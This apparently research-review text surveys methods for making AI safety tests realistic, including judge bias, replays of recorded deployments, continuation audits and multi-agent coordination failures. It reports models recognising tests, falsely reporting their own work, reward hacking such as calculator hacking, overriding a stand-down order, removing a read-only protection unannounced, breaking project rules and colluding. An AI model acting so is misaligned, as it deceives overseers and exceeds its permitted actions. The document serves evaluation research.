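The second method in the study, the Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness (DISH), runs the target inside the actual software that people use for coding, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore the real ones, which removes the errors that imitating them could introduce. DISH intercepts the traffic between this software and the model so that the auditor can still supply the user's messages and tool results.

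On 24 coding scenarios, the win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were one or two percentage points and not statistically significant. Adding critique refinement to DISH produced the highest win rate for every target, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

DISH alone did not reduce stated awareness, possibly because most of the scenarios gave the target a chance to do something drastic, such as copying itself to another machine, and a genuine system prompt doesn't make that chance less strange.

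The researchers therefore also staged 50 ordinary tasks from real Claude Code sessions and compared each with its original. With either method, the win rate stayed below 20% for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is a much larger gap than Souly and colleagues found when they made the same comparison with older models. Part of the explanation is probably that newer models are better at recognising tests, but the studies don't prove this because they used different real sessions and judge prompts. A replica that passes a realism check with one model should be checked again with the model that succeeds it.

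When the researchers compared each staged trajectory with all 50 real ones instead of only its original, the win rate for Opus 4.8 reached 27% with critique refinement and 29% with DISH. Small errors in the environment may be easier to spot when the two trajectories share a task.

### Judges that favour the second trajectory

All the win rates above depend on the judge giving the same answer whichever trajectory comes first. Menon, a researcher in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, tested this in spring 2026. The experiment used ten Petri trajectories about shutdown and evading monitoring, and ten real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Each judge compared every Petri trajectory with every real conversation three times in each order.

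Both judges were more likely to consider a test realistic when it came second. The win rate in that position was 30 to 43 percentage points higher for Sonnet 4.5, depending on the scenario, and 7 to 9 points higher for Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 described one trajectory as a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine research when it came second.

Researchers can present each pair in both orders and average the results, as Menon recommends. This stops the order from favouring one side, but it does not recover what an unbiased judge would have answered. Suppose a judge decides a share *q* of pairs by position alone, always choosing the second, and that the win rate in the remaining pairs is *w*. Then the balanced win rate is

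*W* = (1 − *q*) *w* + *q* / 2.

If *w* is 5% and *q* is 40%, *W* is 23%. The tests would appear almost halfway to parity, although the judge nearly always recognised them when it based its answer on their content.

Menon found such a discrepancy. When the judges rated each trajectory alone on a scale from 0 to 10, no test scored higher on average than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. In balanced pairs, the win rate was 4.4% to 7% for Opus 4.5 and 28% to 45% for Sonnet 4.5. Under the simple model above, position could explain at least half of Opus 4.5's figure but not all of Sonnet 4.5's. The rest may come from the difference between the two questions. Menon leaves open which question better reflects the recognition that matters during a test.

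The experiment was small, with two judges from one developer, and it used a shorter judge prompt than Kissane and colleagues did. But Menon found a similar bias in Sonnet 4.5 on tests made with Kissane and colleagues' method of supplying real prompts and code.

### Which comparisons survive

The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% that Kissane and colleagues reported also came from Sonnet 4.5, the judge with the larger bias. How much of the rise that bias could explain depends on how they ordered the pairs. If they balanced the order, a bias of the size Menon measured could explain much of the rise, but not all of it. If they always put the test second, a 30-point bias that appeared only in the harder comparisons could explain nearly all of it.

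The evidence is stronger for the direction of the change than for its size. Kissane and colleagues also found improvements in stated awareness and in ratings of single trajectories, neither of which depends on the order of a pair. If a judge chooses by position when it is unsure, more choices by position mean that the tests have become harder to recognise. In that case, a higher win rate still indicates progress, but it does not reliably measure the distance to parity.

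Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced the order of their pairs and had GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 judge each other's coding audits. Both critique refinement and DISH still improved on standard Petri, so the gains did not come only from tailoring the audits to the model that judged them.

Souly and colleagues randomised the order of the trajectories in each pair, so a judge that always chose the second one would score 50%, which would look like perfect realism. Such a bias is unlikely to explain their result for ordinary tasks, because the same models distinguished the sabotage scenarios from real use and gave similar answers for staged and real tasks when they saw one trajectory at a time.

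Even a balanced win rate can rank two methods inconsistently. Averaged over five versions of an experiment with Opus 4.7, DISH trajectories beat standard Petri ones in 59.2% of direct comparisons. Yet DISH trajectories beat the real sessions in only 13.6% of comparisons, while Petri ones did so in 15.8%. Ahlqvist and colleagues found this contradiction in 13 of 250 tasks. In all 13, the Petri trajectory had won against the real session in one order and lost in the other, so the order of presentation probably contributed.

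A developer testing its own replica could reasonably keep the judge, the real trajectories and the prompt fixed, publish the win rate for each presentation order separately, and compare scores only between versions of that replica. Scores of 26% and 33% from two studies with different judges do not show which replica is more realistic.

### What realism does to behaviour

If models behave better when they recognise a test, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The results are mixed. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026), who used Gram, a tool similar to Petri, to test Google's Gemini agents for sabotage. More realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced the measured rate of sabotage to near zero.

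| Change to the test | Effect on misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Realism filter and revised seed instructions | Similar for most models, but several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative |
| Real prompts, tools and code | No significant change in reward hacking by Sonnet 4.5 |
| Gram: more realism and fewer nudges | Sabotage fell to near zero |
| Critique refinement | Rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash; fell for GPT-5.5 |

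Misbehavior may fall because agents overlook the opportunity for it. After revising Petri's scenarios, Anthropic's researchers read the trajectories in which models took fewer drastic actions. The chance to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, and some models missed or ignored it. A run in which the opportunity goes unnoticed doesn't show that the agent would have declined to misbehave.

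A realistic scenario may also lack whatever provoked the misbehaviour. In one standard audit, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station. It found falsified reports, was ordered to stand down and learned that another false report would reach the regulator within an hour. It overrode the order and alerted the regulator. In the version with critique refinement, no permit limit had been exceeded, nobody ordered the agent to stop and the manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved system and left the remaining decision to management. With critique refinement, the number of audits in which GPT-5.5 scored high for drastic initiative fell from 13 to five.

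The drop in Gram could have a similar cause. The researchers changed the realism and the nudges together, so the combined result does not show which mattered. Fewer nudges would reduce sabotage even in an agent that never considered whether it was in a test.

The rise for Sonnet 4.6 was different in kind, as the number of its audits that scored high for going along with a seemingly legitimate request went from 4 to 19. In a standard audit, the system prompt openly described an illegal drug market, the user asked for MDMA, and Sonnet 4.6 refused nine times. After critique refinement, the prompt resembled that of an ordinary online shop and the user asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searched the listings, returned a ranked table, and objected one turn later.

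Reduced suspicion of a test could explain this, but the disguise also made the harmful purpose harder to see, which might have made even a model that had never heard of safety testing slower to refuse. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 refused in their own versions of the scenario.

For Opus 4.8, much of the increase came from false reports about its own work. It told one director that a notice had gone to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. Longer audits gave it more chances to make such errors. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8, and also rose for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5.

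Critique refinement therefore made the requests subtler, the pressure weaker and the conversations longer at the same time. Its results are good evidence that blunt scenarios miss some kinds of failure, but much weaker evidence that the models had been behaving well because they recognised the blunt scenarios as tests.

To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers need to change only the signs of a test and keep the request, pressure and length the same. *WARP*, the study of browser agents, came close to this. Attacks succeeded less often after an explicit sign of evaluation, which shows that recognition can change behaviour, at least when the sign is unmistakable. The scenarios with an impossible test also kept the central temptation the same while the surroundings became more realistic, and Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the tests about as often as before. Kissane and colleagues caution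 that this is a preliminary result for one model, and that some models might change their behaviour only when they are almost certain they are in deployment.

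## Replays of recorded deployments

A replay starts from a recorded real session and has a new model continue it, so the request and everything before it are genuine. Petri and similar tools instead invent a scenario and try to make it look real. For example, the online shop could take last month's conversations with its old refund agent, delete the agent's final reply from each one, and have a new model write that reply.

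Unlike invented scenarios, replays can also estimate how often a failure will happen. If the shop picks the conversations at random, the share in which the new model misbehaves is a forecast of the share in deployment. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made such forecasts for ChatGPT in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they could compare the forecasts with what the released models did.

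### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. It works as follows:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives them the prefix, and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model, meaning the one that OpenAI plans to release, writes the next response.
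3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, then freeze the instructions for the model that grades each one. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

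The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, it tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing the result of a tool call.

The chat study tests only one response at a time, which can include tool calls but ends when the model hands the conversation back to the user. Such a replay could show the refund agent falsely telling a customer that the money is on its way, but not paying again two messages later when the customer complains. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. That may hold for chat, but an agent's mistakes can build on one another over many steps.

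### Forecasts and observed rates

To measure a forecast's error, the researchers divide the larger of two rates by the smaller:

*E* = max(*r*<sub>1</sub> / *r*<sub>2</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sub>1</sub>).

The error is the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000 responses, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5. The table gives four of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 responses.

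| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was its worst for GPT-5.4. It predicted a sharp fall to 1.7, but the rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The method did much better on lying about tools, which also more than tripled. Assuming no change would have badly underestimated the rate of lying about tools.

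Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But copying the previous model's rates would probably produce a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others in every model.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

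These percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and Challenging Prompts got seven. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model produced an unsafe response. Without those three, the simulation got nine of ten right and Challenging Prompts got seven. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16. The simulation was probably better, but by less than the percentages suggest. A developer also can't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the 92% is not the chance that any particular forecast is right.

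The simplest alternative is to assume that nothing will change. To compare the two, the researchers scored each forecast *p* against the number of flagged responses, *K*, in a sample of *N*:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

The loss is higher when the forecast assigned a lower probability to the observed count. For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation had a lower loss than the "no change" forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Three categories largely determined the average. Deployment Simulation did much better on lying about tools, but not by enough to offset its worse results on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

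Measured by the error ratio, the simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when developers most need a warning.

The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. In the table, *p* is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

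| Version | Lower loss than "no change" | Lower loss than Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected, after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

The only forecasts made entirely before the release therefore did not clearly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and say readers should not treat the final comparison with Challenging Prompts as confirmation.

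There is less evidence on whether the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers report that it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it, but this was a retrospective test on one fairly common behaviour. The grader could also be a weakness. If it misses the same kinds of lies before and after the release, the forecast will match the observed rate and both will be too low.

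### Errors from the environment and from the prefixes

A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model write different things from users of the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on prefixes from its own deployment, once these were available. The ratio of forecast to observed rate then splits into two factors:

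forecast / observed = (forecast / same-model simulation) × (same-model simulation / observed).

The first factor varies only the prefixes and keeps the model and simulated environment the same, while the second varies only the environment and uses prefixes from the same deployment. The two can partly cancel out. For example, if old prefixes double the rate and the simulated environment cuts it to a quarter, the forecast will be half the observed rate.

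The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone must have distorted the rate of calculator hacking at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live service. They have since fixed this.

Old prefixes mattered less, though the researchers believe they should have used more recent ones. Within a single deployment, the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation.

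A developer can check the environment before a release by simulating the current model on its own recent conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that such a check on GPT-5.5 had a median error of 1.2x. To forecast changes, OpenAI now compares simulations of the new and old models, so that any bias common to both cancels out. The shop could also replay its old refund agent. If the replay doesn't reproduce the agent's known rate of double refunds, the developers should fix the replica before they rely on it to test the new agent.

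Improving the simulation between releases can make earlier forecasts harder to check. By July 2026, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened, so it did not carry out the fifth step of the method. A developer who wants to build a record of accurate forecasts should keep a working copy of each version of the simulation.

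### Whether models recognise a replay

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label finished trajectories as tests or real use. Separately, they searched the model's reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want.

| Source of trajectories | Labelled as tests | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.076% |
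| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0.84–76.0% |

The traditional tests included mathematics exams, coding benchmarks and scenarios that invite a model to scheme. GPT-5.2 appears to have recognised many of them by their format, such as an exam-style question. In most of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The simulated conversations closely match real ones partly because each is a real conversation with a new final response, and GPT-5.2 wrote both the original and the new responses. The result shows that regenerating a response adds no obvious sign of a test. A different model might still notice that it hadn't written the earlier replies, and a long task with simulated tools might look less real.

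### Coding agents with simulated tools

An agent's work is much harder to replay than a chat. *τ-bench* and Mirror Dimension can reset a replica to a known state, but a recorded session may have depended on files, websites and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems instead could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent.

Playing back the recorded tool results in order is not enough. As *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) points out, an agent may harmlessly look up two records in the opposite order from the recorded run. A fixed recording would then return the wrong record for each request, and the agent would fail because of the test.

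Williams and colleagues instead used a tool simulator. They replayed about 120,000 trajectories in which OpenAI's own employees had used its coding agent, Codex, with GPT-5.4. The new model was GPT-5.5. The simulator, which also ran on GPT-5.4, had four aids:

- **The original trajectory.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can receive the same result. The simulator can also reproduce a temporary fault, such as a lost connection. This helps less when the new agent takes a different route.
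- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator has a container with the right version of the project, including files that the employee had not yet saved to its version history. It can run any command there that doesn't need outside systems.
- **A database of earlier tool calls and results.** These come from other sessions and show what a given tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a service would probably return without changing anything.

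Another model then compared pairs of trajectories that were identical except for the final turn, which was real in one and simulated in the other. The simulated version's win rate was 11.6% without the aids and 49.5% with all four, close to parity. Each aid the researchers tested on its own raised the rate, and the gains appeared to be cumulative.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results from an earlier version of this test, run before that model's release. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly always in minor ways. It was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on which code it could change, or act when an employee had only asked a question. Both models reached the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of trajectories, and neither reached the highest. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use by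 its own staff, not as a direct measure of safety for the public.

### What a win rate near 50% leaves open

A win rate of 49.5% shows that one judge could not reliably pick out the simulated sessions. The judge ran on GPT-5.4, the same model as the simulator, and a newer or differently trained model might notice signs it missed. But the researchers strengthened the judge's instructions over eight rounds as they improved the simulator, which makes the result more convincing than a test against an unprepared judge.

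A tool result can also look real and be wrong. Suppose the shop replays a session in which a payment request timed out and the old agent tried again. The new agent checks the payment ledger first, which the old agent never did, so the record doesn't contain the answer and the simulator has to invent one. A ledger with one refund and a ledger with none would look equally realistic to a judge, but the correct next action depends on which is true. Read-only access to the provider might not help, because the ledger has changed since the session.

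In replays of agents, the simulator becomes less accurate as the new agent departs from the old one's steps, and these departures are often what the developers want to study. An average over 120,000 trajectories could hide poor results in the sessions that diverged most.

Williams and colleagues also compared behaviour, which is stronger evidence than appearance. They simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions and found that it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. OpenAI describes the differences as just about within the margins of error. The simulator could consult GPT-5.4's real sessions, so this check does not establish that the forecasts for GPT-5.5 were accurate.

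In any case, simulated tools leave the systems behind them untested. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) tested customer-service agents before release, using invented responses for tools that change data. The tests caught faulty tool calls and a configuration error, but could not cover delays, lasting changes to data or side effects in the real systems, any of which could cause the double refund.

### Public conversations as a substitute

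Only the developer has private logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of anonymised conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to the release. The researchers had three newer models rewrite the final response in each of 100,000 conversations.

Estimates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It is therefore good enough for a rough estimate of how common a problem is, but not for deciding between two similar models.

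It works less well for agentic behaviour. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times larger in six agentic categories, including lying about tools, than in the rest. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because a category with few cases can produce a very large ratio. The cause is clear from the sampled conversations, about two-thirds of which had no more than two user messages and 3% of which consisted of a single greeting.

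A model's full reasoning helps a grader tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't see that either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour modestly, from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to rank models from four developers. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This is surprising, because Petri tests models with rare and serious temptations, while WildChat consists mostly of ordinary chat. Perhaps a model's everyday conduct predicts how it acts under pressure. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less encouraging explanation, that common faults such as overconfidence largely determine Petri's overall scores, but they leave the question open.

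Public records of agents at work are harder to reuse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) replays real agent sessions to test whether models recognise evaluations, but it makes no tool calls during the replay because it doesn't have the users' files and software. Researchers can use this kind of replay to test how a model judges a session, but not to observe what it would do next.

### Continuation Audits

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, combined a public record with a staged ending. They studied overeagerness, meaning actions that go beyond what the user would reasonably expect. Their sessions came from SWE-Chat, a public dataset of people working with coding agents. The method has five steps:

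1. Convert the recorded sessions to a common format.
2. Write a seed instruction for the behaviour of interest, and instructions for a judge.
3. Have a language model choose a natural place to cut each session.
4. Let an auditor continue the session from the cut, as in Petri.
5. Have judges read the whole trajectory but score only what the target did after the cut.

In one scenario, the target's login fails while it is publishing code, and a nearby file contains a colleague's valid credentials. In another, a file that the target needs to edit is marked read-only. In the third, the user asks questions but never requests a change. Lim and Neo ran each scenario on 100 sessions with each of three models, for a total of 900 audits. Each audit had at most three exchanges after the cut.

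The judge compared 90 of the audits with a separate set of real sessions for realism. The audits had a win rate of 0.42, the real sessions they started from had 0.43, and scenarios the auditor built from scratch had 0.29. The 0.43 is a useful baseline because it is the score this judge gives to sessions that are certainly real.

However, much of each audit was real, since the judge saw the recorded part along with the continuation. The win rate varied greatly between sessions but hardly at all between scenarios or targets, which suggests that the recorded part largely determined it. The figures also come from only ten source sessions. They show that a short staged ending doesn't make a real session look unrealistic, but a longer one might. In five of the 900 audits, the target seemed unsure whether it was in a test, and it never said outright that it was.

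| Scenario | Audits with the behaviour, per 100 | Model with the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a colleague's credentials | 1 to 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Gets around a read-only file | 87 to 94 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Changes files when asked only questions | 6 to 31 | Kimi K3 |

The rankings in the first two rows depend on differences of at most seven audits in 100, so they may not hold in a larger study. Kimi K3's lead in the third row is clearer, at 31 against 15 for the next model, but some of those 31 may be trivial. A person who checked ten audits from this scenario disagreed with the judge three times, each time over edits to comments or documents, which the judge's instructions counted as violations.

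The high rates for read-only files are also ambiguous, because an agent might reasonably take the error for a broken setting. In one audit, though, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised that the protection was deliberate, removed it and never told the user. To reduce the ambiguity, Lim and Neo repeated the scenario with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule in place, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits, sometimes after acknowledging the rule. The Kimi K3 result is the study's strongest behavioural result, because misunderstanding the error can no longer explain it.

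All the targets were continuing sessions recorded with Claude, and they may have behaved differently than they would have after their own work. The auditor made up the tool results without access to the full code. In some audits the target never came across the colleague's credentials, which partly explains the low rates in the first row.

### Adding a single request

LURE, which Ivanov and Africa published in 2026, alters the recorded session less. According to Lim and Neo, it replays a real agent session and appends one request that tests the agent's conduct. The refund agent's developers could take a finished session and add a message from a manager asking the agent to delete a record of the refund.

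Adding only one message gives an auditor little to get wrong and allows the same request to be sent to every model. But some failures take several turns to develop. In the read-only scenario, the user and the agent first discuss a feature, then the agent tries to build it and runs into the error. A single request could not lead up to the error as naturally.

Neither method estimates how often an agent misbehaves in deployment. The auditor made the file read-only in every audit of that scenario, so the 94% rate applies only when GPT-5.6 Terra encounters such a file and doesn't measure how often that will happen. Deployment Simulation keeps the original mix of situations and can estimate frequency, but that mix may include very few read-only files. The shop could use random replays to find out how often payments time out, then staged endings to see how the agent responds to a timeout.

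### Privacy and access to logs

Real sessions contain names, addresses, business secrets and sometimes passwords. OpenAI used only conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only totals. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts best describe the remaining traffic.

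Removing personal details from a recording can change the test result. OpenAI suspects that such removal led the grader to wrongly flag some of GPT-5.5's statements as fabricated. In a refund session, replacing an order number in the customer's message but not in the database would make a competent agent fail. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* recommends that an expert in the business review redacted records before testing.

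*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from their past sessions, asks participants for consent one conversation at a time. They see exactly what the researchers would receive from each conversation and choose which ones to upload. This gives them more control than a single setting for all conversations, but they may withhold sessions in which something sensitive or embarrassing happened, and those may also be the ones where an agent did the most damage.

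OpenAI also wrote the forecasts, ran the graders and measured the outcomes itself, and nobody outside the company can repeat the work with the same data. Sheahan and Carroll propose that developers help build public datasets from consenting users, then check them against private logs, as they did with WildChat. They particularly want long sessions in which agents use tools.

### Requests that no old session contains

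A replay includes only what people asked of the old system. If the shop lets its new agent offer store credit, no recorded customer will have bargained for it, and the replay would miss the kind of failure that cost Andon Labs' vending agents so much. Williams and colleagues caution that their results for successive GPT-5 models do not show that the method can handle a large change in a model's abilities.

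Old records also cover only the tasks that people chose to give the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that these records omit tasks rejected before they entered the queue, and that people may submit different tasks when the system changes. If the shop's staff handled every disputed charge themselves, replays of the old agent's sessions would include no disputed charges, however many sessions the shop sampled. Replays can also miss very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

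*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends setting aside data from a later period that developers do not look at while they improve the system. The shop could adjust its agent using sessions from January to May, then replay those from June. A much worse result in June would be a sign that customers' requests were already changing. The developers would still have to write new scenarios for store credit by hand, then release the feature in stages.

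## Tests with several agents and the detection of coordination failures

The refund agent has worked alone so far, but the shop could divide the job among several agents. One could talk to customers, another could screen requests for fraud, and a third could make the payments. This could lead to a coordination failure, which arises from how the agents interact, even if each agent's steps look correct.

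Testing the agents one at a time will usually miss a coordination failure, because one agent's output becomes another's input and an unchecked error can pass from one agent to the next (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026). Accidents can also happen when every component works as designed.

### How agents fail together

The shop's agents could fail in at least six ways:

- Lost or misread handoffs. A handoff is the transfer of a task or information from one agent to another. The customer agent writes "refund the lamp", and the payment agent refunds the whole order.
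- Stale shared data. An agent reads a record, another agent changes it, and the first acts on the old value.
- Duplicated work. Two agents pick up the same complaint and both send the customer a voucher.
- Mutual waiting. The fraud agent waits for a photograph of the returned item, while the customer agent waits for the fraud agent's approval before it asks for one.
- Errors passed on. The customer agent records the wrong order number, and the other agents process that order flawlessly.
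- Collusion. Agents cooperate against the interests of the people they work for, for example when two shops' pricing agents keep their prices high.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error passed through a chain of forecasting agents. The later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found substantive evidence, and the chain produced a confident probability anyway. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Adding agents to review the work can therefore make the result worse.

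*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that when agents work for different owners, the same act may be loyal to one owner and a failure for another. For example, if a supplier's agent keeps its lowest price secret from the shop's agent, a tester has to decide whose interests count before calling that a fault.

### Two sales of the last lamp

Suppose the shop has two sales agents, one on the website and one on the phone, and one lamp left in stock. Both agents receive an order for the lamp at nearly the same time.

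| Time | Website agent | Phone agent | Recorded stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Reads a stock of 1 | | 1 |
| 10:00:05 | | Reads a stock of 1 | 1 |
| 10:00:20 | Confirms the sale and writes 1 − 1 = 0 | | 0 |
| 10:00:25 | | Confirms the sale and writes 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

Each agent checked the stock, found a lamp, sold it and updated the record, so each log looks correct. Even the final stock of zero is what the developers would expect after one sale. The fault appears only when they compare the stock with all the orders:

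opening stock + deliveries − units sold = closing stock.

Here the left side is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, but the recorded stock is 0. Checking only that stock never falls below zero would miss the fault.

An ordinary test would probably miss it too, because the orders have to overlap. If two orders arrive at random times within an hour, and each agent takes 20 seconds between reading and writing, the chance of an overlap is about 1.1%. Developers can instead control the sequence of the agents' steps. If two agents each read once and write once, there are six possible sequences, and in four of them both agents read before either writes. Testing all six is easy, but with ten steps per agent there are 184,756, so developers should pause the agents only where they read or change shared data.

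The usual fix is for the database to accept a new stock figure only if the old one hasn't changed since the agent read it. The phone agent would then receive an error, and the test should also check what the agent tells the customer.

### Twelve handoffs

A small chance of failure at each handoff adds up over a long process. If a case passes through 12 handoffs, each 97% reliable, and failures are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

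0.97<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.69.

Nearly a third of cases would therefore contain at least one failed handoff. For 95% of cases to have no failed handoffs, each handoff would have to succeed about 99.6% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent. The overall success rate could be as high as 97% if the same difficult cases cause trouble at every handoff, or as low as 64% if no case fails more than once. The developers therefore have to measure the whole chain, because the reliability of each handoff determines only this range.

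A case can still succeed after a failed handoff if the next agent notices and repairs the failure. If receiving agents caught and repaired half of the failures, each handoff would be effectively 98.5% reliable, and all 12 would succeed in about 83% of cases. The developers could therefore improve the success rate a lot by having each agent check an order number against the database before it acts.

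### Rules for the shared state

The stock equation is an example of an invariant, a rule that the shared state must always satisfy. The shop could also require that refunds never exceed the original payment, that every approved refund is paid exactly once, and that each open case belongs to exactly one agent. A time limit on open cases would reveal agents waiting for each other, which leaves no incorrect record.

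A program can check these rules throughout the run as well as at the end. Some rules are broken briefly during normal work, such as between a payment and its entry in the ledger. The program should check those rules only when no operation is in progress.

Such checks are valuable because a failed run may otherwise look normal. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. But an invariant can catch only the faults its author anticipated. If the payment agent misreads "lamp" as "lampshade" and correctly processes a refund for a lampshade from the same order, the refund may still satisfy every rule.

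### Labelling failures by type

Testers have to read trajectories to find faults that no rule covers. A shared list of failure types lets several readers count the same things. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators, and identified 14 failure types in three groups. The first group covers faults in the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring another's input. The third covers poor checking of the result.

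Experts who labelled 15 trajectories independently reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and 0.79 on systems that had played no part in developing the list. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

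Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels so that they could cover 1,642 trajectories. The model agreed with the experts 94% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about 74% of the time, presumably because most failure types are absent from most trajectories. Developers who look only at the 94% would therefore overestimate the model's reliability as a labeller.

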